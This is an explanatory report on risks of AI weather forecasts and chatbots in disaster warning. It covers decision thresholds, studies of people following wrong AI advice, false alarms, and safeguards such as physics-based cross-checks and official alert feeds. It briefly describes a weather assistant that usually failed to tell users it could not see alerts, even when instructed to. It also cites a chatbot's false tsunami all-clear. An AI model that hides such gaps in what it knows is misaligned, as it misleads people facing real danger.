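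Training on examples in the right language can help. For *CrisiLangs*, Gonella, Menini and Guerini (2026) had native speakers translate 1,000 English warning messages into Italian, German, Greek and Bulgarian. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on most of the messages and tested it on 100 events. In all five languages, its warnings resembled the reference messages more closely than the original model's did. At the setting that produced the least varied text, the average overlap score rose from 0.21 to 0.33. Native speakers tended to prefer less varied output, which makes sense for a warning. However, the scores measure similarity of wording and meaning, not whether a warning is accurate. All five languages also have far more training text than Tigrinya.

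In *Large language model applications in disaster management*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025) reviewed 70 studies and noted that disasters are rare and unevenly documented. But none of the tests described here compares a model's accuracy in well-documented places with its accuracy in poorly documented ones. The fire records and weather alerts came from the United States, which documents its hazards unusually well. To separate a lack of local facts from a lack of text in the language, researchers could ask the same questions, in the same language, about towns with long and short records.

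## Why do plausible false outputs lead to bad decisions?

A false forecast does harm when someone believes it and acts differently as a result. The amount of harm depends on the cost of protection, the loss a disaster would cause and the disaster's true probability. In experiments, people often follow wrong advice from AI, and even experts sometimes do, though less often. Researchers have barely tested whether plausible errors mislead people more than obvious ones do.

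### When a forecast should change a decision

The cost-loss model, which dates from the 1950s, describes a choice between paying for protection and risking a loss. Protection costs C whether or not the event happens. An event without protection causes a loss of L. If the event has probability p, doing nothing costs pL on average, so protection is worthwhile when

p > C/L

Suppose it costs a town 1 unit to put up its flood barriers, and a flood without them would cost 50. The threshold for putting them up is then a flood probability of 1/50, or 2%. The table shows what three wrong forecasts would cost the town on average.

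| True chance of flood | Forecast | Town's decision | Average cost | Cost of the best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0%, from a collapsed ensemble | Do nothing | 2.5 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 10%, from a hallucinated signal | Put up barriers | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 40%, from a poorly calibrated model | Put up barriers | 1 | 1 |

The third forecast is the furthest from the truth but does no harm, because both it and the true probability are above the 2% threshold. An error matters to this town only if it moves the forecast across that threshold. When it does, the average extra cost is L multiplied by the distance between the true probability and the threshold. Needless protection can therefore add at most 1 unit of cost, while failing to prepare for a flood that is certain to happen adds 49.

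Low thresholds like this one are common. *GenCast* (2023), the paper that introduced the ensemble model, gives 0.01 to 0.2 as typical ratios of cost to loss for severe weather. A 50-member ensemble is coarse at the bottom of that range, because each member counts for 2%. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which concerns rain forecasts for the next six hours, uses the rule that a user acts when the share of members showing the event reaches the threshold. Under that rule, one member showing the event is enough for this town to act.

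Even a perfect 50-member ensemble sometimes leads to the wrong decision under this rule. If the true chance of a flood is 5%, about 8% of the time no member will show one (0.95⁵⁰). If the true chance is 0.5%, at least one member will show a flood 22% of the time, and the town will put up its barriers needlessly. A single flood invented by a model can have the same effect. Users with still lower thresholds may get little help from current models. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) found that rain and wind forecasts provided little value at ratios below 0.01.

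The cost-loss model suggests that probabilities are useful to people who must make yes-or-no decisions, because users with different thresholds can each turn the same probability into the right decision for them. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, describes the opposite belief as common. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* compared an ensemble with a single yes-or-no forecast of unusually warm weather one day ahead. The single forecast was better than no forecast only for users with thresholds between about 6% and 56%, while the ensemble helped those between 1% and 71%. The town, with its 2% threshold, would gain nothing from the single forecast.

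Memorisation can push a forecast across the threshold in either direction, because it makes outcomes in the training data look more likely than they are. Suppose a new storm begins like one in the training data that caused no flood, and 80% of the ensemble's members copy that storm's ending. The rest come from the correct distribution, in which 5% of such storms flood the town. The forecast probability of a flood is then 0.2 × 5%, or 1%, and the town leaves its barriers down. If instead the recorded storm did cause a flood, and the true chance this time is 0.5%, the forecast will be about 80% and the town will put up its barriers needlessly.

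### How often do people follow wrong advice?

A person usually decides whether to act on a model's forecast, and could reject a bad one. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line. Each call concerned a man in a mental health emergency, and the researchers randomly varied his race and religion. Participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police, and were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

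Without AI advice, neither race nor religion significantly affected participants' decisions. Other participants received recommendations from a language model that the researchers had biased towards suggesting the police for Black and Muslim men. With this advice, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for Black men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for men described as Muslim as for other men. The figures for non-experts were 1.55 and 1.72. If a clinician called the police for 30% of the white men, odds 1.54 times as high would mean calling them for about 40% of the Black men. Any one of these recommendations could have been reasonable, so a participant who saw only eight cases had little chance of spotting the bias.

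When the biased model only flagged a risk of violence, without recommending a response, the disparities were no longer significant. But flagging also made good advice less influential. An unbiased model's recommendation to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of doing so by 2.74, while a flag multiplied them by 1.57.

Training in AI doesn't prevent the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. These physicians had an average diagnostic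 score of 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the difference was 14 points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, the scores on those fell by about 28 points.

Every physician in that trial had access to ChatGPT, so we can't tell from it whether flawed advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below baseline.

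Good early performance can lead people to accept a system's later errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. In much the same way, people can come to trust a weather model after months of good forecasts of ordinary weather, then rely on it for a rare storm that its training data hardly covered.

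### Time pressure, confidence and feedback

Emergency managers often have to decide quickly. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with AI suggestions. They had limited time for half the images. AI advice improved their estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert abandoned a correct estimate because of a wrong suggestion.

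Time pressure didn't make this happen more often, but it made the errors larger. An earlier paper on the same experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), measured how far experts moved towards wrong suggestions when they accepted them, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). The average rose from 0.58 to 0.65 under time pressure. Those averages are based on about 40 cases at most, and Rosbach and colleagues note that other studies have found both more and less reliance on automation when people are rushed.

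Stated confidence also influences people. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), participants answered questions alone, then again after seeing a language model's answers and stated confidence. Their accuracy rose from 62% to 70%, but their average confidence rose from 69% to 85%, so the gap between the two grew from 7 to 15 percentage points. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) calculates the risk by multiplying how often a model's confidently worded answers are wrong by how often people rely on such answers. For example, if 20% of these answers are wrong and people rely on 70% of them, the risk is 14%. A developer can therefore reduce this risk without making the model more accurate, by having it sound confident less often when it is wrong.

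People can learn to distrust a bad adviser, but mainly when they find out it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss science and logic questions with a language model that was either always right or always wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each question, they came to accept the right model's answers 67% of the time and the wrong model's 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they accepted the right model's answers 38% of the time and the wrong model's 48% of the time.

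The researchers instructed the model to argue for its assigned answer as persuasively as it could, so the results may overstate how persuasive an accidental error would be. But feedback on rare disasters is even scarcer than it was in the experiment. A town that doesn't raise its flood barriers when the true chance of a flood is 5% will stay dry 95% of the time, and its planners may conclude that the forecast was right.

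### People also discount good advice

The opposite mistake, rejecting correct outputs, is common too. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave physicians difficult cases with or without access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 participants, physicians with the model had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so those who could use it gained almost none of its advantage. They may have rejected its correct suggestions or not known how to get the best answers from it.

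In forecasting tasks, people tend to settle between their own estimate and the advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) tested 69 people over 32 rounds each. They gave a weight of 0.65 to advice from a company's AI and 0.55 to advice from a human expert, but these estimates are uncertain enough that the true weights could be equal. With a weight of 0.65, someone who expects 100 and receives a forecast of 200 will answer 165. Participants' final forecasts were more accurate on average than their first ones.

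Other research that Rosbach and colleagues cite found that people moved only about 30% of the way towards advice, when moving halfway would generally have been more rational. Moving too little can cause a bad decision. If a forecaster puts the chance of a flood at 0.5%, sees a correct model forecast of 5% and moves 30% of the way, they will settle on about 1.9%. The town will then leave its barriers down, as it would with a collapsed ensemble.

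Someone who always gives advice the same weight will rely on it too much when it is wrong and too little when it is right. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites evidence of this from Balakrishnan and colleagues, who found that people relied too heavily on algorithms when their own knowledge was more valuable and too little when it was less valuable.

### False alarms and lost trust

A hallucinated flood could do more damage than the expense of one needless set of barriers if it made people ignore the next warning. Suppose each false alarm adds 1 unit to the expected loss from future floods because fewer residents respond. Putting up the barriers then costs 1 + (1 − p) on average, and the town's threshold for doing so rises from 2% to 3.9%. If the true chance of a flood is 3%, the town should no longer put them up.

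Evidence for this "cry wolf" effect is mixed. Two surveys of Americans compared people's responses to tornado warnings with the share of warnings in their county that had been false alarms. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 804 people soon after severe storms, and *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the Southeast. Two studies in Japan looked at flood and heavy-rain warnings. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* surveyed 997 residents of the Kyushu region, and *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* used data from 419 residents of Chiba Prefecture.

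| Survey | Measure of false alarms | Where false alarms were more common, people took |
|---|---|---|
| US, 804 people | Actual share | Less protective action |
| US, 804 people | Share people perceived | No significant difference |
| Southeastern US, 4,162 people | Actual share | No significant difference |
| Southeastern US, 4,162 people | Share people perceived | More protective action |
| Kyushu, 997 people | Share people perceived | Less protective action |
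| Chiba, 419 people | Share people perceived | No significant difference |

Trainor and colleagues' estimate implies that residents of a county with 10 percentage points more false alarms would have about 18% lower odds of taking action. But people's own sense of how common false alarms were didn't match the county figures, so it's unclear how those figures could have changed their behaviour. Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" and note that most earlier research on hazards had found no effect.

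Simmons and Sutter, cited by Trainor and colleagues, linked high false alarm rates to 29% to 40% more tornado deaths and injuries. Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima (2025), in *Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties*, found that Japanese municipalities with more false alarms tended to suffer more casualties and greater losses in the 2018 floods. Neither result proves that false alarms caused the harm. Steep terrain, for example, could make floods both harder to forecast and more deadly.

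Repeated warnings can also lose their effect even when they are true. *Use of mobile phone data to measure behavioral response* (Elejalde, Naushirvanov and colleagues, 2025) tracked 580,000 phones during the 2024 wildfires in Valparaíso, Chile. Within 90 minutes of the first evacuation alert, the number of phones connected in the warned areas fell by 80%. The first alert of the following day had no visible effect, although the danger was real. Many residents had already left, so this is not evidence that people had stopped believing the alerts.

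Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) concludes that false alarms generally don't make people less likely to respond, as long as they understand the basis for the warning. Warnings based on a generative model could be harder to explain. A forecaster can explain that a storm turned out to sea, but may not know why a model produced a storm that was never likely. None of these studies tested warnings based on generative models.

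### When many agencies use the same model

Agencies that use the same model tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. Suppose each of five agencies has a 10% chance of missing a flood. If their errors are independent, all five will miss one flood in 100,000. If they all follow the same model, all five will miss one flood in ten. Each agency is as reliable as before, but when one fails to issue a warning, the people it serves can no longer rely on a neighbouring agency to warn them.

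Agreement between two agencies is also less informative when they share a model. Suppose the chance of a flood on a given day is 1%, and a model signals 80% of floods but also gives a false signal on 10% of days without one. After one signal, the chance of a flood is 7.5%. A second signal from an independent model of the same quality would raise it to 39%. If the second agency uses the same model, the chance is still 7.5%, and a planner who doesn't know the model is shared will overestimate it fivefold.

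Different models aren't necessarily independent, because developers often train them on the same data. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN and GenCast both forecast hurricane winds that were too weak, perhaps because both had learned from ERA5.

A shared model can still be the better choice if it is accurate enough. If it misses 2% of floods and the five separate models each miss 10%, sharing it cuts the average number of misses by four-fifths. But the chance that every agency misses the same flood rises from 0.001% to 2%, so a region that depends on help from its neighbours might reasonably prefer separate models. One advantage of a shared model is that when one agency finds an error, the developer can correct it for all of them.

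### Is a plausible error worse than an obvious one?

Few experiments address this question directly. NEJM Clinician calls the risk from plausible-sounding errors a "fluency trap", but the trial in Pakistan had no group that received obviously wrong suggestions for comparison. *Augmentation or erosion?* says that fluent, confident language plausibly makes people defer more to AI, but that none of the studies it covers tested this.

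In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that made errors on either easy or hard diagrams, then had them bid for the chance to use it and win 50 cents if it succeeded. People who had seen it fail on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen it fail on hard ones bid 25 cents, a difference that was not statistically significant. People did bid less when the tool made more errors. But participants always received a summary of the errors, so the experiment measured how people judge a tool once they know about its errors and couldn't show whether they would notice a subtle one.

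Some indirect evidence suggests that errors do more harm when they are harder to notice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. In a small study of ChatGPT users, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), visible problems such as broken links made some participants less confident, but participants still ended up agreeing with 9 of 13 wrong answers.

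The cost-loss model shows when it matters whether a fault is obvious or plausible. Suppose the true chance of a flood is 5% and a faulty model shows none. If the fault is obvious, the town can use another forecast that correctly gives 5%, and put up its barriers at a cost of 1 unit. If the fault is plausible and the town believes the faulty forecast, it will leave the barriers down and lose 2.5 units on average. Grok's false all-clear for Hawaii was an error of this kind, because anyone who recognised it as false could have checked the official bulletins.

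Noticing the fault may not help if the town has no other forecast. If its only other guide is the historical record, which puts the chance of a flood at 0.5%, the town will leave its barriers down whether or not it believes the model, and pay 2.5 on average. This is most likely to happen in places with short records and few forecasts, where sparse data also make the model more likely to be wrong.

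An obvious error can do more harm than a plausible one if it discredits a correct forecast. Suppose a map correctly shows a 5% chance of flooding but misspells the names of towns, as the weather service's map of Idaho did. If half the households dismiss the warning, and each household faces the same costs as the town, the average cost is 1.75 units per household. The average would be the same for a correctly spelled map that wrongly showed no flood risk, if half the households believed it and the rest protected themselves.

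## Which safeguards help forecasters and emergency managers?

Two safeguards have the best evidence. Forecasters can run a physics-based model alongside an AI one, and developers can connect language models to official warnings. Other measures often involve a trade-off. For example, a filter that removes impossible floods may also remove possible ones larger than any on record. Most official guidance on these measures is not legally binding.

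### Running AI and physics-based forecasts side by side

A physics-based forecast can show an event that an AI model has left out, or cast doubt on one that the model has invented. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run both a physics-based and an AI ensemble every day since July 2025. At the launch, ECMWF (2025) reported that the AI ensemble did better on many measures, by up to 20%, but had a lower resolution. FOX Weather's *NOAA launches 3 new AI-driven global forecasting models* describes three AI-based systems that the US weather agency introduced in December 2025: a single forecast, an ensemble, and a hybrid that combines AI and physics-based members.

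Each kind of model has its own weaknesses. According to WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, the first version of NOAA's single AI forecast was better at predicting cyclone tracks but worse at predicting their intensity. A forecaster who knows this can use it for a storm's path and another source for its wind strength. To help forecasters choose, ECMWF publishes scorecards that compare its two systems and lists the known problems of each. People still make the final judgement. "You still need the human forecaster to digest all of these models," a scientist named Schreck told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

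Forecasters can also average the forecasts. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), an evidence review by European science academies for the European Commission, says this can improve accuracy when the AI model isn't clearly better than the alternatives. The table shows what averaging would do for the town whose flood barriers cost 1 unit to put up and prevent a loss of 50, so it acts when the forecast chance of a flood is above 2%.

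| True chance of flood | AI forecast | Physics-based forecast | Average forecast | Cost using AI | Cost using physics | Cost using average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 10% | 0.5% | 5.25% | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

Averaging protects the town when the AI ensemble has collapsed, but not when it has hallucinated a flood. The physics-based forecast is right in both rows, but a real forecaster wouldn't know that in advance. Someone with time to investigate why the forecasts disagree might do better than someone who averages them.

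The AI ensemble starts from the same analysis of current weather as the physics-based ensemble, according to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*. If that analysis misses a developing storm, both ensembles may miss it, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

Dueben and colleagues argue that weather centres will have to keep running traditional physics-based models alongside generative ones, because the output of generative models is so hard to check. Generative models learn from a mixture of observations, reanalyses and simulations, so it is almost impossible to say how reliable a particular signal is, such as a change in storms as the climate warms. Running both systems also means continuing to pay for the supercomputers that physics-based models need.

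### Simulating rare events on purpose

Physics-based simulations can supply examples of events that the record lacks, but most of the computing time goes on ordinary weather. To get about ten heatwaves with a 0.1% yearly chance, a researcher would have to simulate 10,000 summers. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, reduced this cost by using an AI model to choose which simulations to continue:

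1. They started 400 simulations of a simplified climate model, PlaSim, from nearly identical weather on 2 July and let them drift apart.
2. They paused the simulations on 22 July, 27 July and 1 August. At each pause, an AI model trained on 100 years of PlaSim weather made 100 quick forecasts from each simulation. These predicted the average temperature over France, or over the US Midwest, in the first week of August.
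3. They used the average of the 100 forecasts as the simulation's score. They copied simulations with high scores and ended many with low scores, which kept the total at 400.
4. They changed each copy very slightly so that the copies would develop differently, and PlaSim continued the simulations.
5. They gave each simulation a weight that reversed the effect of the selection when they calculated probabilities.

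At the first selection, the expected number of copies was

exp(1.6z) / average of exp(1.6z)

where z is the number of standard deviations by which a simulation's score exceeds the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, a simulation with z = 2 becomes about seven copies, while one with an average score has a 28% chance of surviving. Each of the seven copies then counts as about one-seventh of a simulation. The final set therefore contains many extreme heatwaves without making them look common.

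The AI model only selects simulations, and PlaSim produces all the weather. A bad AI forecast can waste computing time and make the estimates less precise, but it can't add a heatwave that PlaSim would never produce. When Lancelin and colleagues generated 50,000 simulations with the AI model alone, it got the frequency wrong even for heatwaves expected about once a decade.

Estimates of heatwave frequency from 400 guided simulations were accurate for events as rare as 1 in 50,000, compared with only about 1 in 50 for 400 ordinary simulations. An older selection method, which scores simulations by their current temperature, failed for heatwaves rarer than about 1 in 100 and wrongly suggested that heatwaves could get no hotter. Extreme value theory gave ranges that included the right answer, but for heatwaves of about 1 in 10,000 they were up to four times as wide as those from guided simulations.

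For heatwaves that rare, the method produced more than 100 times as many examples as ordinary simulation for the same amount of physics-based computing. The gain in the precision of the estimated probability was also above 100 for the Midwest. For France it peaked at 25, for heatwaves of about 1 in 2,500, and fell to 10 for the rarest ones. Lancelin and colleagues think the fall is probably a sampling error.

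These figures exclude the computing time for the AI forecasts. Each simulation covered 37 days, but the forecasts used to score it covered about 3,600. The AI model ran only about ten times as fast as PlaSim, so the forecasts would have taken roughly ten times as long as the simulations they guided, which cancels most of the gain. However, PlaSim needs unusually little compute. AI models can be 10,000 times as fast as a full weather model, and the forecasts would then add only about 1% to the computing time.

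Lancelin and colleagues started all the simulations for a region from one day's weather, so a "10,000-year" heatwave is one that occurs in 1 of 10,000 simulations from that start. For France, they chose the start that had led to the hottest early August in 100 simulated years. PlaSim's sea temperatures repeat every year, and its grid squares are about 300 kilometres wide. The researchers did not test whether PlaSim's rarest heatwaves resemble real ones.

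They suggest training AI weather models on such heatwaves to reduce missed events, much as Sun and colleagues proposed for cyclones, but they haven't tried it. A developer who did so would need to keep the weights. Without them, the new model would learn that extreme heatwaves are common and overestimate their probability.

### Rejecting impossible output

Physical limits can prevent some hallucinations, by ruling out negative rainfall, for example. ECMWF says version 2 of its AI ensemble, in use since 12 May 2026, limits the values of certain variables to make forecasts more physically consistent.

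Even a simple safeguard, such as ruling out negative rainfall, can bias forecasts if developers apply it after the model has run. Suppose a model generates rainfall of −2, 0 and 5 millimetres at three places, an average of 1 millimetre. Replacing the negative value with zero raises the average to 1.7, so doing this everywhere would make the forecasts too wet. If developers instead build the limit into the model during training, the model can adjust its other values.

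Limits based on past weather are much riskier. Before Dubai's storm of April 2024, a filter that rejected any rainfall more than 50% above the area's record would have set the limit at about 50 millimetres in 12 hours. It would have removed the correct warnings from GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model. A limit based on similar storms elsewhere would have kept them.

A stricter filter removes more impossible events but also more rare ones that could happen. Suppose a model generates 1,000 floods for a river valley. Fifty are impossible, ten are rare floods caused by rain on frozen ground, and 940 are ordinary. The filter rejects floods that look unusual, so it never removes an ordinary one.

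| Filter | Impossible floods left | Frozen-ground floods left | Frozen-ground share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 10 | 1.0% |
| Moderate | 5 | 8 | 0.8% |
| Strict | 1 | 1 | 0.1% |

With the strict filter, almost every remaining flood is possible, but a planner would underestimate the most damaging floods tenfold. The moderate filter leaves four more false floods but keeps seven more of the most damaging ones. Developers can avoid much of this problem by automatically rejecting only output that breaks a physical law and sending other unusual output to a forecaster. Checking it takes the forecaster's time, and there may be a lot to check during a major storm.

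### Making output more varied

Forcing a model to produce more varied output can reduce mode collapse, but it can also add false events. For example, the river's floods crest at either 2 metres or 6 metres, but every member of a collapsed ensemble might crest at 2 metres. If a developer widens the ensemble by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2 metres, the spread is correct, but some members now crest at heights such as 4 metres, which never occur on this river.

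The new ensemble passes a test of its overall spread, but 24% of its members now crest between 3 and 5 metres, where no flood can crest, and 16% have a negative depth. Only 7% crest above 5 metres, although half of all real floods do. The developer has added impossible floods and barely reduced the shortage of high ones. To produce the missing 6-metre floods, the model needs examples of them or physics that can generate them.

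Early stopping and removing duplicates from the training data, the main remedies for memorisation, can leave a model with too little information about rare events. A developer who fixes mode collapse, hallucination or memorisation should therefore test again for the other two.

### Controls on language models

Connecting a language model to official information greatly reduced errors in two sets of tests. In Fadurudeen's tests of a weather assistant, access to alerts eliminated false reassurance. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, access to fire records changed the answers from mostly wrong to mostly right. However, the assistant then depends on the data feed, and any error in the source will pass into the answer.

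A standard format makes official alerts easier for software to read. ITU's *Artificial intelligence for communications* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, advises using the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP). A CAP message has separate fields for details including its time, its severity and whether it is a real alert or a test. A program that checked that last field could have kept Fadurudeen's test tsunami messages away from users, provided the sender had labelled them correctly.

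CAP messages can also have an expiry time, which stops an assistant from repeating an old warning. But an expired message doesn't mean the danger has passed. Suppose an assistant had stored Hawaii's tsunami warning at 2:43 pm on 29 July 2025, lost its connection and treated the warning as over after an hour. It would have given an all-clear at 3:43 pm, more than three hours before the tsunami arrived. When a stored warning expires, the assistant should check for a new bulletin and, if it can't find one, tell users that the warning's status is unknown.

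Fadurudeen's assistant usually failed to disclose that it couldn't see alerts, even when instructed to, so telling a language model to admit ignorance isn't enough. It is more reliable to have ordinary software check its connection to the alerts and, if the connection has failed, show a fixed message that directs people to the official source. Users would lose the assistant's help during an outage, but they wouldn't receive an invented all-clear.

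A person can also approve output before publication, if there is little enough to check properly. At two minutes each, a single warning or map is quick to check, but 9,000 chatbot replies would take 300 hours. Human approval would therefore have suited the Idaho wind map better than Grok's replies about the tsunami. Reviewers will also miss some errors. If 5% of drafts contain an error and the reviewer catches 80% of those drafts, 1% of published items will still be wrong.

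Human reviewers may miss AI errors, since even experts sometimes follow wrong AI advice. SAPEA says human approval protects people only if the reviewer can understand and question what the AI recommends. It found no evidence on how much human control different crisis tasks need, but it cites research in which people relied less on bad advice when a system prompted them to think critically about it.

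The US National Weather Service uses human review for some of its own AI-assisted writing. Du, Fu and colleagues (2026) state in *Office of Modeling and Development (OMD) AI/ML Modeling Strategy (2026-2031)* that people reviewed and extensively edited all the text that AI contributed to the strategy. The service is also considering checks beyond a quick read-through. The programme for an August 2026 workshop, published by NOAA (2026), lists a talk titled "'Looks Good to Me' Doesn't Clear the Bar" on automated tests of language models.

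All these controls need ongoing maintenance. The National Weather Service uses AI to translate warnings, and Smart Cities Dive reports that the service cut its annual translation contract from about $1 million to $600,000 in April 2025. A federal report said the cut left the service with "limited ability" to update and improve the translations.

### Recalibration and testing before release

Recalibration corrects a model's probabilities by comparing its past forecasts with what happened. If a model gave a 10% chance of flooding on 200 days and floods followed on 4 of them, recalibration would lower its 10% forecasts to 2%. With so few floods, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%, so the town with a 2% threshold still can't be sure whether to put up its barriers.

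Recalibration can't recover a kind of flood that the model never produces. Suppose the model gave a 0% chance of flooding on 5,000 days, and floods occurred on 25 of them. Recalibration would raise the forecast to 0.5% for every such day. That is right on average, but it is below the town's threshold and doesn't identify the 25 flood days. A correction can also go too far, as happened with heat records in the test by Wessel and colleagues.

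SAPEA advises frequent recalibration because the climate and local conditions change. Forecasts also need recalibrating after a model upgrade. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-68* (2026) announced a new version of NOAA's single AI forecast on 27 July, about seven months after the first one launched. A correction based only on live forecasts from the first version would have drawn on less than a year of weather. Developers can rerun a new version on past weather with little computing, but its forecasts for years in its training data may look more accurate than its forecasts of new weather will be.

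Testing by region and type of event can reveal failures that an average hides. If a flood model is right in 97% of 900 tests on well-monitored rivers and 77% of 100 tests on poorly monitored ones, its overall accuracy is 95%, but someone on a poorly monitored river would want to know the 77% figure. The World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency, takes this approach. Its *Artificial intelligence* calls rigorous verification essential before operational use and describes work on comparing models across regions and events. In a pilot project in Malawi, local forecasters produce their own AI forecasts, compare them with existing ones and assess whether they are useful for warnings.

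Developers rushed this step during the COVID-19 pandemic. SAPEA reports that reviewers found a high risk of bias in most of the AI models they assessed for reading chest scans. In some datasets, the scans of infected patients came from one setting and those of uninfected patients from another, so a model could score well by recognising the setting instead of the disease. A flood model could similarly pass a test by recognising the river if all the floods came from one river and all the dry days from another.

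Testing can continue after release. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-60* (2026) announced that two new websites would publish checks on all three of NOAA's AI systems from 17 June, about six months after launch. The websites let outsiders see how the models perform on new weather. But Dueben and colleagues warn that as tests increasingly shape development, models may do well on whatever developers test and be trusted more than they should be in other situations. Keeping some regions and types of event out of the routine tests would help detect this.

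### What the law requires and what official bodies advise

According to SAPEA, the European Union's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they assess emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or ambulances, or decide which patients need care first. Providers of these systems must manage risks throughout each system's life, use representative data, keep records, allow human oversight and pass an assessment before sale. SAPEA interprets the oversight rule as a ban on fully autonomous decisions in high-risk uses. It described the law in December 2025, before all of it applied.

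General early warning and risk prediction systems are not on the high-risk list unless they directly affect dispatch. A general-purpose language model isn't high-risk by itself, but a company that builds one into a dispatch system must meet the requirements for the whole product. Systems used only for national security are exempt. SAPEA found that many existing crisis tools fall short of the high-risk standards. For example, their developers have not consistently included human approval or tested it under stress.

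SAPEA presents policy options with their advantages and disadvantages, including sharing data standards, training crisis staff in AI and designing tests for crisis tools. It also says that during an emergency, teams need to see how uncertain an output is, when not to use the tool and how to overrule it.

The ITU report recommends, but does not require, building in failsafes, testing chatbots with the people who will use them, and prioritising traditional methods if the risks of AI are considerable or unclear. One of its examples is a UNESCO disaster chatbot piloted with 150 people in Rwanda, where evaluators found problems with village dialects. The report's survey of research covers 2018 to 2021, before ChatGPT, so it offers little evidence about current language models.

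The weather agencies' guidance is also mostly advice. ECMWF's *Forecaster User Guide* helps meteorologists use both ECMWF systems well, and the National Weather Service's notices describe changes to its models. WMO (2025) says that AI must complement existing forecasting methods, not replace them, and stresses that national weather services should be the single official voice. But the document is a call for cooperation, so it doesn't oblige a technology company to check official bulletins before its chatbot tells people that a tsunami warning is over.
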